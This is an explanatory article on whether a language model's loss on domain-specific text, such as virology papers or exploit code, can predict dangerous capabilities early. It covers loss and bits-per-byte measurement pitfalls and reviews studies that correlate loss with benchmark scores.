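# Loss on domain-specific text as an early indicator of dangerous AI capabilities

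## What loss on domain text measures, and what it is asked to predict

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so it falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the pieces that follow.

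Anyone with access to those probabilities can compute loss on any text, including virology papers, code for breaking into software, or code for training AI systems. Some people who test AI models for dangerous abilities hope to use falling loss on such text to tell, during training and with little compute, that a model is getting close to being able to do dangerous work in that field. This may not work, because loss may fall without the model becoming able to do anything new, or because loss on the field's own text may add no information beyond loss on ordinary web text.

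### Scoring one sentence

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into them. Suppose it splits "The virus binds the receptor." into six tokens. The table shows invented probabilities that two imaginary models assign to each token given the text before it, along with the negative natural logarithm of each probability.

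| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln p | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| virus | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| binds | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| receptor | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Average (loss) | | 2.12 | | 1.89 |

The logarithm turns a probability into a penalty. A token that the model was certain of costs nothing, and every halving of the probability adds the same 0.69. Loss is the average penalty per token. For a text of T tokens,

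$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Perplexity gives the same information on another scale. Model A's perplexity is about 8.3, the same as if it spread its probability evenly over 8.3 tokens at every step; model B's is about 6.6. Loss per token and perplexity both depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. For that reason, *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports perplexities for two model families without comparing them. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes.

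The two imaginary models differ only on "binds" and "receptor". Predicting the other four tokens mostly takes grammar and a general sense of how such sentences go. Real technical prose is similar. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with a detachable part for each specialised field. When they switched one part off, the extra loss was concentrated in a sparse set of tokens specific to that field. Loss on a virology paper therefore largely measures how well a model predicts ordinary English, and to a lesser extent how well it predicts the virology.

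### General loss and domain loss

A model can score very well on a text simply because it was trained on that text. Loss therefore measures prediction only on held-out text, which developers keep out of training and reserve for measurement. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), which uses perplexity to find surprising scientific papers, treats any earlier exposure to those papers as invalidating the method. Deleting exact copies of the test text from the training data may not be enough. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) also removed the evolutionary relatives of their test protein sequences.

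General loss is loss on a broad held-out sample of web text or of the training mixture. Domain loss is loss on held-out text from one field. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports one model's perplexity on five fields:

| Held-out text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 11.01 |
| Mathematics problems (DM Math) | 8.14 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 7.90 |
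| Legal texts (FreeLaw) | 5.76 |
| Code (GitHub) | 3.74 |

Code is very repetitive, so almost any model will predict it more easily than a physics paper. This model's low figure for code therefore doesn't show that it is better at programming than at science. Comparisons make sense on the same text, either between models or between stages of one model's training. Versions of the model trained further on clusters of related documents reached 3.42 on the code and 9.92 on the scientific papers, and the differences from the original model's figures on those texts are meaningful.

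Loss also depends on a text's format. Scientific papers share a layout and tone whatever their subject, so a model that has read many of them will predict a virology paper better without knowing more virology. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers into the common part of their training data so that the loss on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics reflected the subject more than the format.

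### An older idea: compression as a test of intelligence

The use of prediction to measure ability predates current language models. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a proposal by Mahoney to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with a test of how far a program can compress text. Compression and prediction are mathematically the same problem. A program that gives a token the probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so model A would need about 18.3 bits for the sentence about the virus and model B about 16.3. Model B gives two of the tokens twice the probability that model A does, which saves one bit on each.

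According to Legg and Hutter, the best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while humans, who can draw on knowledge of the world and the logic of an argument, needed about 1. The gap served as a measure of what the machines lacked. They also mention the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. The reasoning behind it is that no program could do this extremely well without a good model of both English and the world. They also record the objection that a powerful compressor might not translate easily into a general-purpose intelligence. Much the same objection applies to domain loss, since a model's ability to predict virology papers does not show that it can help someone work with a virus.

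### The tasks

For virology, the best-known outcome measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images, and many describe an experiment that has gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test focuses on troubleshooting because success in a laboratory depends on it, and because researchers often learn it from colleagues rather than textbooks. This is a problem for domain loss, which only measures how well a model predicts written text. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also reports separate scores for the questions without images, and these are the natural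 scores to predict from loss on text.

In cybersecurity, the outcome is a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools) a known software vulnerability. The agent must use it to run unauthorised code, and proves it has done so by retrieving a secret value that cannot be reached legitimately. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended vulnerability rather than an easier way in.

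In an AI research task, an agent might have to speed up a slow script for training a small model without changing the result, using a fixed amount of computer time. The danger here is less direct, since a model that does such work well could speed up the development of its successors. In August 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below that threshold in AI self-improvement. If that assessment is right, AI research was the field where a warning about OpenAI's own models could still come early. The leading models have already passed the experts on the virology test, so a warning there would mostly help with weaker models that are catching up.

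### Why evaluators want something smoother

Tests like *ExploitGym* are close to what evaluators care about, but they give almost no signal until a model can nearly pass them. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) gives an example from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned (trained further) for security work. On ExploitBench, which splits exploitation into 16 mechanically checked steps, the model reproduced vulnerabilities but never got further. If the test had recorded only completed attacks, the model would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not navigate the code. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), where agents work from a software patch, single runs of OpenAI's Codex recovered the vulnerability 68.3% of the time and produced a working exploit 11.7% of the time.

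Harmless benchmarks show the same pattern. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized models score close to chance on standard tests of school mathematics, trivia and programming, but that the probability they give to the written-out correct answer is still informative. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy scores on individual tasks also vary considerably between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and that bits per byte on the same tasks generally gives smoother trends.

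One *CyberBinGym* run cost $35.53 and took about 2.7 hours on average. Computing a loss is cheaper and faster because it takes only one pass of the model over a fixed text, with no agent or judge. It also works on a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, accordingly lists perplexity on scientific and technical text as something developers can measure before ordinary benchmarks apply. Partial credit, as in ExploitBench, also gives a finer scale, but it still needs a model that can act as an agent.

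### Three claims

The statement that domain loss predicts dangerous capability can mean any of three things:

1. Correlation. Models with lower loss on a field's text do better at that field's tasks.
2. Added predictive value. Someone who already knows a model's general loss can predict its success better after learning its domain loss.
3. Early warning. Domain loss reaches some recognisable level well before the model begins to succeed.

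Correlation is the easiest to check, since it takes only a loss and a score for each of a set of models. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a close relation between loss and score in six harmless domains, including mathematics and code. But in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), training loss correlated poorly with how well models handled very long texts, even when they were trained on long texts. Loss is an average over all tokens, and perhaps too few of them depend on something many pages back to affect the average much.

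Showing that domain loss gives early warning requires evidence about timing. An evaluator would have to set a loss threshold in advance, follow models through training or across generations, and record how much more training passes before the first successes, as well as how often models reach the threshold and no success follows. A smooth loss curve alone does not provide this evidence. If a model starts to write working exploits at a loss of 1.85, a loss of 1.90 is a warning only to someone who already knows that threshold, and nobody knows the threshold for a task that no model has yet done. It has to be estimated from easier or related tasks. The Frontier Model Forum says it is challenging to extrapolate final capabilities from early snapshots of training.

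### Why added predictive value is hard to show

Larger models trained on more data have lower loss on nearly all text. From weaker to stronger models, loss on virology papers will fall, but so will loss on recipes, court judgments and sports reports. Scores on the virology test will rise over the same range. Loss on any of these kinds of text would therefore correlate with the scores, so a correlation with virology loss would not show that virology text predicts them better than other text does.

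In symbols, let G be general loss and D domain loss, and suppose that across a set of models

$$D = a + bG + r.$$

Only the remainder r, the part of domain loss that general loss does not account for, can add to the prediction. If G and D had a correlation of 0.99, r would hold about 2% of the variation in D, and the uncertainty about D's separate effect would be about seven times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. A few dozen models will not settle much under those conditions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that its runs, across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text, all fell onto a single curve when plotted against general validation loss alone. That left little for a domain loss to explain, although the runs were not designed to differ in how much they had learned about any particular field.

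To get a large r, researchers have to train models with more or less of one field's text. Roland and colleagues did this with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that models trained without a field's text fell further behind unrestricted models as size increased. They speculate that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can learn from any text, and that specialised learning makes up a growing share of the improvement as models grow. If so, domain loss would add more information for large models than results from small models suggest.

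A direct test would use models with similar general loss but different loss on hazardous text. It would fit two predictors of success at hazardous tasks on some of the models, one using domain loss and one not, and compare their errors on the remaining models. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

Maiwald and colleagues come closest to supporting the claim that domain loss adds predictive value. They trained protein models with and without viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised loss on viral proteins by 0.16 nats (the natural-logarithm unit used in the table of tokens) and changed loss on other proteins by less than 0.01. In models of 3 billion parameters, filtering also lowered the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. General loss therefore barely changed while domain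 loss and performance both worsened, as the claim requires. But these models predict masked positions in amino-acid sequences, not prose, and the ability to rank mutations falls far short of the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmarks yet connect such measurements to biological risk for this class of model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise tests biological models on sequence modelling, mutation effects and virulence.

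Studies of ordinary language models tend to leave out either loss on domain text or the outcome it is meant to predict. Roland and colleagues measured loss on virology and cybersecurity text but did not test their models on hazardous tasks. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Perplexity on prose and code did not change significantly, but they did not report loss on the hazardous text itself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also found less hazardous knowledge after filtering, with general knowledge preserved, and it too used question answering as its outcome.

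Part of the gap is due to the cost of training large models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) state that they studied medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to give any signal on actual dangerous capabilities. Their smaller models were too weak even for the medical benchmarks, so they used loss instead. Researchers who train many models with different data are mostly training models that would fail every hazardous task, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, mathematics and ordinary code.

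## When two models' losses can be compared

General loss accounts for most of domain loss, so domain loss can improve a prediction only through the small part that remains. An error of a few per cent in measuring loss can hide that part or create a false one. Such errors are easy to make because two models usually differ in their tokenizers, their training data and how much text they can process at once. Any of these differences can change the loss on a virology paper, even when both models answer questions about viruses equally well.

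### From loss per token to bits per byte

A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one covers more text and is harder to get right. Two models can therefore predict a text equally well and still have different losses per token.

The cost of the whole text does not depend on how anyone counts its parts. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts this as an identity: the information in a text equals the number of words times the bits per word, and also the number of bytes times the bits per byte. The same holds for tokens. If a tokenizer cuts a text of B bytes into T tokens, and the average loss is L nats per token, the total loss is T × L nats. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits, and dividing by B spreads the total over the bytes:

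$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

Take two models, A and B (not the pair in the earlier table), and a text of 10,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens in the text | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Total loss (nats) | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| Total loss (bits) | 7,213 | 6,636 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.66 |

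Model B's loss per token is 15% higher, but it needs 8% fewer bits for the same text. It is the better predictor.

Converting loss to bits per byte is now standard. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, applied the conversion to 90 public models. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it on 18,523 held-out documents, a mix of web pages, books, scientific papers and code that served as a test set for the open model OLMo 3. The conversion is still easy to get wrong. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, report that one of their own scripts converted nats to bits but did not divide by the number of bytes, so it gave 3.20 "bits per byte" for a model whose real figure was below 1.

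### When a tokenizer splits technical terms finely

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the strings that occur most often in a sample of text, so common words become single tokens and rare technical terms are split into pieces. Suppose a model's total loss on a gene name is 9 bits. If the name is one token, the loss is 9 bits per token. If the tokenizer splits it into four, the losses might be 6, 2, 0.7 and 0.3 bits, because the rest of the name is nearly certain after the first piece. The total is still 9 bits, but the average is now 2.25 bits per token. Splitting names this way would lower the loss per token on a paper full of them, even though the model predicts the names no better and the bits per byte stay the same.

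The same distortion affects comparisons between one model's general and domain loss. Maliyawala and Lisal trained a 350-million-parameter model with a small vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Its tokens cover nearly 4 bytes each in prose and fewer than 2 in code. The model's loss on code is about two thirds of its loss on prose when measured per byte, but only about a third when measured per token.

The tokenizer can still affect a model's loss after it is converted to bits per byte. Meister's *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, includes three tokenizers that were built only from English text and whose vocabularies lacked some of the 256 possible byte values. These gaps shifted the affected models' bits per byte on code. Text from specialised fields contains many unusual symbols, so such gaps are more likely to affect results on it than on web text.

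### What bits per byte does not fix

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many papers describe it as independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so its loss is log₂ V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per text but a higher loss on each, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the loss is lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and rises to 3.93 with about a million. On code, it is lowest with about 8,000 tokens. These differences come from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary was built from real text, so common strings take fewer bits even before the model is trained.

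Bits per byte is still a correct count of the bits that a model and its tokenizer together need to encode text, but a change of tokenizer can lower the count without making the model more capable. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network design trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between bits per byte on the benchmark's own text and the score was −0.30, so differences in bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. On two programming benchmarks the correlations were −0.22 and −0.28. The scores varied between tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs, which left little variation to predict. The correlation could still be much stronger among models of very different sizes, but when two models use different tokenizers, slightly lower bits per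 byte is weak evidence of greater ability. The tokenizer seems to matter less for the relation between one loss and another, which barely shifted when Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed the tokenizer in *LLMs on the Line*.

A model can also produce the same string through several sequences of tokens. With a vocabulary of *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ca* and *cab*, it can write "cab" as one token, as *c* + *a* + *b*, as *ca* + *b* or as *c* + *ab*. The probability of the string is the sum over all four, but evaluators score only the sequence the tokenizer would choose, so the measured loss is slightly too high. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that when only one sequence per string is scored, the probabilities of all strings can add up to less than 1. Computing the full sum is impractical for long texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization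 space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems.

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum by sampling 30 tokenizations of each passage. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, two older models, the correction was under 0.5% on most texts, but it was 0.56% on Python, 0.98% on C++ and 2% on transcribed speeches. The standard sequence held the smallest share of the probability for long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" (a group of extinct amphibians), so technical prose probably needs a larger correction than news does. Even 2% is small beside the 8% difference between models A and B, but it matters when two models' losses are nearly equal.

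Special tokens cause smaller discrepancies. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so evaluators either put a special beginning-of-text token before the first token or leave the first token unscored. Maliyawala and Lisal found that this choice changed the gap between their two models by at most 0.001 bits per byte. The choice would matter more for very short texts, such as single commands. An end-of-text token adds to the loss but corresponds to no bytes in the document, so evaluators have to count it for every model or for none.

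Some studies report bits per character instead of bits per byte. The two measures agree on plain English text, where each character takes one byte. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Greek letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, so "β-lactamase" has 11 characters and 12 bytes. On the same text, the two measures differ by a constant factor, so they rank models identically. Errors come from mixing figures from different papers. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that several published results on enwik8, a standard extract from Wikipedia, are labeled "bits per character" but are bits per byte.

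### How much text the model reads first

A model predicts a token better when it has read more of the preceding text, so loss depends on how the evaluator feeds in long documents. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the simplest method, which is to cut a document into consecutive chunks as long as the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a document of 4,500 tokens becomes three chunks, and the model predicts the start of the second and third with almost no preceding text. A model with a longer window gets a lower loss because the document is cut in fewer places.

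A sliding window removes most of this effect. The evaluator moves the window forward by only part of its length and scores only the new tokens. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a window of 1,900 tokens and moved it 512 tokens at a time, so every token scored after the first window had at least 1,388 tokens before it. They gave all 31 models the same window because their benchmark questions were short, and a longer window would have lowered some models' loss without helping them on the questions. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) moved the window by a quarter of its length, so a scored token has on average seven eighths of a window before it.

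Windows with equal numbers of tokens still hold different amounts of text if the models use different tokenizers. In the example, a window of 1,900 tokens covers 7,600 bytes for model A and 9,500 for model B. The difference is greatest where one tokenizer splits the text into much smaller pieces than the other, which often happens with domain-specific text.

Maliyawala and Lisal ran into this problem when they compared their tokenizer-based model with a similar one that reads bytes directly. The tokenizer-based model had trained on sequences of 512 tokens, which cover about 900 bytes of code. In windows of 2,048 bytes, it had to read about 1,150 tokens of code at a time, more than twice its training length. The table gives the tokenizer-based model's bits per byte under two methods. In the first, both models scored the same bytes after reading the same preceding bytes, and neither exceeded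 its training length.

| Held-out text | Matched context | 2,048-byte windows |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| Mathematics | 1.039 | 1.111 |
| Code | 0.600 | 0.843 |

The byte model scored 0.656 on code under the first method and 0.669 under the second, which reversed the ranking on code. The error on prose was only 4%, and a check of general loss might not have revealed it. The ranking on code also reversed, by a smaller margin, when each model used all the context it had trained with, because the byte model then had about twice as much code in its context. Matching the context is not perfectly neutral either, since it limits the byte model to less context than it trained with. These results come from a single run of each model at one small size, so they show that the effect can be large, but not how large it usually is.

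### Different texts have different floors

Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, even when loss is measured in bits per byte, so a model's loss of 0.6 on code and 0.9 on scientific papers does not show that it is better at code. Every general-purpose model that Huang and colleagues tested needed the fewest bits per character for Python code, more for mathematics papers and the most for web pages.

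Part of every text is unpredictable. A closing bracket follows from the code before it, but a paper's methods section doesn't determine the measurements in its results section. Irreducible loss is the loss that no amount of training can remove, so a model can improve only by the difference between its current loss and this floor. If a model's loss is 0.60 on code and 0.90 on papers, and the floors are 0.50 and 0.85, it can still improve by 0.10 on code and 0.05 on papers, which means it is closer to its limit on the papers even though its loss there is higher.

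A single model's loss isn't enough to determine the floor, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated it by fitting curves to the losses of hundreds of checkpoints and extending them. In their formula, the floor depends on both the training data and the test text. Even with unlimited size and training, a model trained only on web pages would therefore approach a different minimum loss on a virology paper than a model trained on web pages and biology papers.

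Improvements are also hard to compare between fields. Huang and colleagues report the figures below, in bits per character, for the smallest and largest of Meta's Llama-2 models they tested.

| Held-out text | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b | Reduction | Reduction in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.612 | 0.527 | 0.085 | 14% |
| Mathematics papers | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.071 | 14% |
| Python code | 0.354 | 0.287 | 0.067 | 19% |

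Measured in bits, the larger model improved most on web pages and least on Python, but its proportional improvement was largest on Python. An evaluator who reports that loss on exploit code is falling faster than general loss has to say which scale they used, because the claim may be true on only one of them.

### Style and substance

Familiarity with the format of scientific papers lowers a model's loss on them, and the same is probably true of code. CodeLlama-7b, a model specialised in code, reached 0.268 on Huang and colleagues' Python text, better than Llama-2-70b, which has ten times as many parameters. Much of that advantage probably comes from knowledge of programming, but some may come from familiarity with the licence notices, import lines and comment conventions of GitHub files.

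Schaeffer and Koyejo measured a related effect in multiple-choice answers. The number of bits that a model needs for the correct answer splits exactly into three costs:

$$-\log_2 p(\text{answer}) = \text{format} + \text{decision} + \text{rendering}.$$

A model's loss on a benchmark answer can be split into three parts. Format measures how unlikely the model is to give any of the offered options, decision measures how unlikely it is to pick the right one among them, and rendering measures how unlikely it is to put that option in exactly the expected words. Accuracy depends only on the decision part. The split was computed for 49 trained models whose tokenizers varied, on four benchmarks and with two scoring methods. The rendering part was zero because each option was a single fixed string. In all 16 combinations of benchmark, scoring method and set of models, format accounted for more of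 the difference in bits per byte than decision did, so most of the difference between these models had no bearing on whether they chose the right answer.

This result concerns short answers and differences between tokenizers, so it does not show that format accounts for most of the difference between models on virology papers. The split is exact only because a multiple-choice question lists every answer that counts. A paper has no such list, so evaluators have to separate style from substance indirectly. Xuyang and colleagues removed copyright headers and metadata from one of their test sets before scoring it. Evaluators can also score a control text with the same format but a different subject. If a model improves as much on botany papers as on virology papers, the improvement is not evidence that it has learned virology in particular.

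### Test text in the training data

Leakage of test text into the training data distorts a comparison between models more than a single measurement, because it usually lowers the loss of some models and not others. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check for leakage.

The usual remedy is to test on text newer than any of the models. Huang and colleagues collected web pages and mathematics papers from September and October 2023 and code from the preceding months, the latest they could get. These test sets go out of date quickly because later models may have trained on them. An evaluator who tracks domain loss across model generations has to keep collecting new text and retest the older models on each new set.

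Recently created text can also contain older material. Xuyang and colleagues used GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they studied. To remove older code, they filtered out near-duplicates with MinHash, a technique for finding documents that share much of their text. They also excluded text written by models, since it could favour models from the same family. Private text, such as a company's internal code, avoids most of these problems, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

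Evaluators can also look for signs of leakage in the probabilities themselves. The Min-K% check averages the negative log-probabilities of a passage's least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%. Ordinary text nearly always contains a few tokens to which a model gives low probabilities. In the six-token sentence about the virus, the lowest fifth is about one token, "virus", to which the first model gave a probability of 0.01. A model that had memorised the sentence would have given even that token a high probability, so an unusually low Min-K% score suggests that the passage was in the training data.

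Huang and colleagues ran this check on their benchmark questions. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the check gave Alibaba's Qwen models much lower scores than all the others, which suggested that they had trained on questions from both, including some of the MATH test questions. The Qwen models also did better on the mathematics tasks than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics part of the analysis. They also suspected that the DeepSeek-Coder models had trained on private data resembling the programming tasks, but they had no reliable way to find out.

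The Min-K% check is harder to interpret on domain text. A model that had memorised a virology paper would give few of the paper's tokens a very low probability, but so would a model that had mastered virology. A low Min-K% score could therefore come from memorisation or from the ability the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Why chat models are poor predictors of text

Most people use language models that have been further trained to follow instructions. A base model's probabilities estimate how a text continues, but after this training they also reflect which replies the developer rewarded. Given half of a virology paper, an instruction-trained model may put some of its probability on a summary or an offer of help, which leaves less for the paper's next sentence. Its loss on the paper can therefore rise even if its knowledge of viruses is unchanged.

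Huang and colleagues limited their study to base models for this reason. They state that fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose compressors, but they did not measure how much fine-tuning worsens the predictions. The effect presumably varies with each developer's training methods, so there is no standard correction.

Task scores have the opposite problem, because base models often fail to present an answer in the required form. Xuyang and colleagues could not extract any code from 136 of the responses that the base model StarCoder2-3B gave to a Python benchmark. After brief training on 4,995 correctly formatted examples, that number fell to 1. It therefore makes sense to measure loss on each base model, then give every model the same further training before measuring task success. Even so, the distinction between base models and models with further training is not sharp, since some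 developers include instruction data in pretraining.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chance also affects the result. When Huang and colleagues drew three random samples of 131 million characters from the same collection of web text, a typical model's loss varied by about 0.002 bits per character between them. Scoring every model on the same documents removes most of that variation. A comparison of two models' domain losses is fair under these conditions:

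- Both models score the same documents, and the evaluator divides each total loss by the same number of bytes.
- Both have the same preceding text for every stretch they score, and neither reads more at once than it did in training.
- The documents and close copies of them are absent from both models' training data.
- Both are base models.
- The evaluator also reports loss on a control text with the same format and a different subject.
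- If the tokenizers differ, the evaluator does not treat a gap of 1 or 2% as a real difference.

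## Comparisons across public models: does loss on matching text predict scores better?

Studies comparing publicly available language models consistently find that models with lower loss on a field's text score higher on tests in that field. It is less clear whether the text has to come from that field. The main comparison suggests that it does, but part of the difference it reports comes from using different sets of models, and much of the rest is a difference between web pages and technical text of any kind. Nearly all the evidence concerns general knowledge, mathematics and ordinary programming. The only study of hazardous knowledge covered here did not measure loss.

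### Thirty-one models and three kinds of text

Huang and colleagues chose three collections of text and matched each to benchmarks in the same field, using 12 benchmarks in all. They tested 19 general-purpose models in every field, nine code models only on programming, and three mathematics models only on mathematics. A correlation of −1 between loss and score would mean that all the models lie on one downward-sloping straight line, so that lower loss always goes with a higher score.

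| Field | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages (131 million characters) | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Programming | Python code (98 million) | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers (101 million) | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 |

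These correlations are strong for models from different developers, with different tokenizers and designs. A correlation of −0.95 means that a straight line accounts for about 90% (0.95 squared) of the variation in scores. Individual models can still be far from the line. Falcon-40b, Llama-1-30b and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b all have a loss of about 0.32 bits per character on Python, but their average programming scores are 20.7, 21.1 and 32.0.

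Loss seems to predict benchmark scores better when the text matches the benchmark more closely. Loss on web pages had a correlation of −0.890 with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, while loss on a small collection of textbooks had a correlation of −0.930. The strongest correlation in programming was −0.946, for DS-1000, which tests data science. Huang and colleagues think this is because much of the recent Python code on GitHub is for data science and machine learning.

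The researchers studied only well-trained models, because the scores of models that have not yet acquired an ability are mostly noise. They warn that the relation between loss and scores may not hold before the ability appears, which is when an early warning would have to work.

### Scoring mathematics against web pages

Huang and colleagues deliberately mismatched texts and benchmarks to test whether loss on any large body of text would predict scores. When they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, the correlation weakened from −0.953 to −0.623 and the typical error rose from 3.1 to 8.9 points. When they compared knowledge scores with loss on Python code, the correlation weakened from −0.935 to −0.826. They concluded that the linear relation between loss and scores depends on how well the text matches the field being tested.

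The drop in mathematics is partly an artefact of comparing different sets of models. The published losses and scores for each model reproduce −0.953 only without the three Qwen models, which had probably been trained on some of the benchmark questions, and with the three mathematics models. They reproduce −0.623 only with the Qwen models and without the mathematics models. Qwen models have high mathematics scores for their loss on web pages, so including them weakens that correlation in particular.

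A fair test uses the same models throughout, so the table gives correlations for the 16 general-purpose models other than Qwen. The paper does not report these correlations, but they follow from its published losses and scores.

| Text for measuring loss | Knowledge scores | Programming scores | Mathematics scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | −0.94 | −0.73 | −0.79 |
| Python code | −0.90 | −0.92 | −0.91 |
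| Mathematics papers | −0.92 | −0.90 | −0.97 |

Loss on the matching text gives the strongest correlation in every column, which supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion. But most of the margins are small. For example, loss on mathematics papers predicts programming scores almost as well as loss on Python does. Only loss on web pages is a much weaker predictor, and only for the two technical fields.

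Llama-2-13b predicts web pages better than Mistral-7b does, with a loss of 0.581 against 0.605. But Mistral-7b has the lower loss on both Python and mathematics papers, and it scores about 10 points higher in both fields. Ranking the two models by loss on either technical text would therefore give the correct order for technical work, while ranking them by web loss would reverse it.

An evaluator who tests whether loss on virology papers predicts virology scores therefore needs to compare it with loss on a control text such as botany papers, not just with loss on web pages.

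Newer models show the same split between web and technical text. In a table that Huang and colleagues updated during 2024, Llama-3-8b has about the same loss as Llama-2-70b on mathematics papers (0.430 and 0.429) and a lower loss on Python, but a clearly higher loss on web pages. Qwen2-72B also has a higher loss than Llama-2-70b on web pages (0.550 against 0.527) and a far lower one on Python (0.207 against 0.287). The table gives no benchmark scores for these models. No later study appears to have repeated the mismatch test, and every model in that test is now at least two years old.

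### Tasks that need two skills, and how much text is enough

Some tasks draw on more than one field. Huang and colleagues had 15 models solve the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by writing short programs. The models' scores had a correlation of −0.731 with loss on Python alone and −0.787 with loss on mathematics papers alone. Averaging the two losses strengthened the correlation to −0.929 and reduced the typical error in predicting scores from at least 12.5 points, using either loss alone, to 7.5.

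Many hazardous tasks are mixed in the same way. Writing an exploit, for example, requires understanding the target program, its documentation and how the machine handles memory. If the result carries over, loss on exploit code alone could be a poor predictor, and an evaluator should measure loss on a mixture of texts that covers the parts of the task. Nobody has checked this for a hazardous task.

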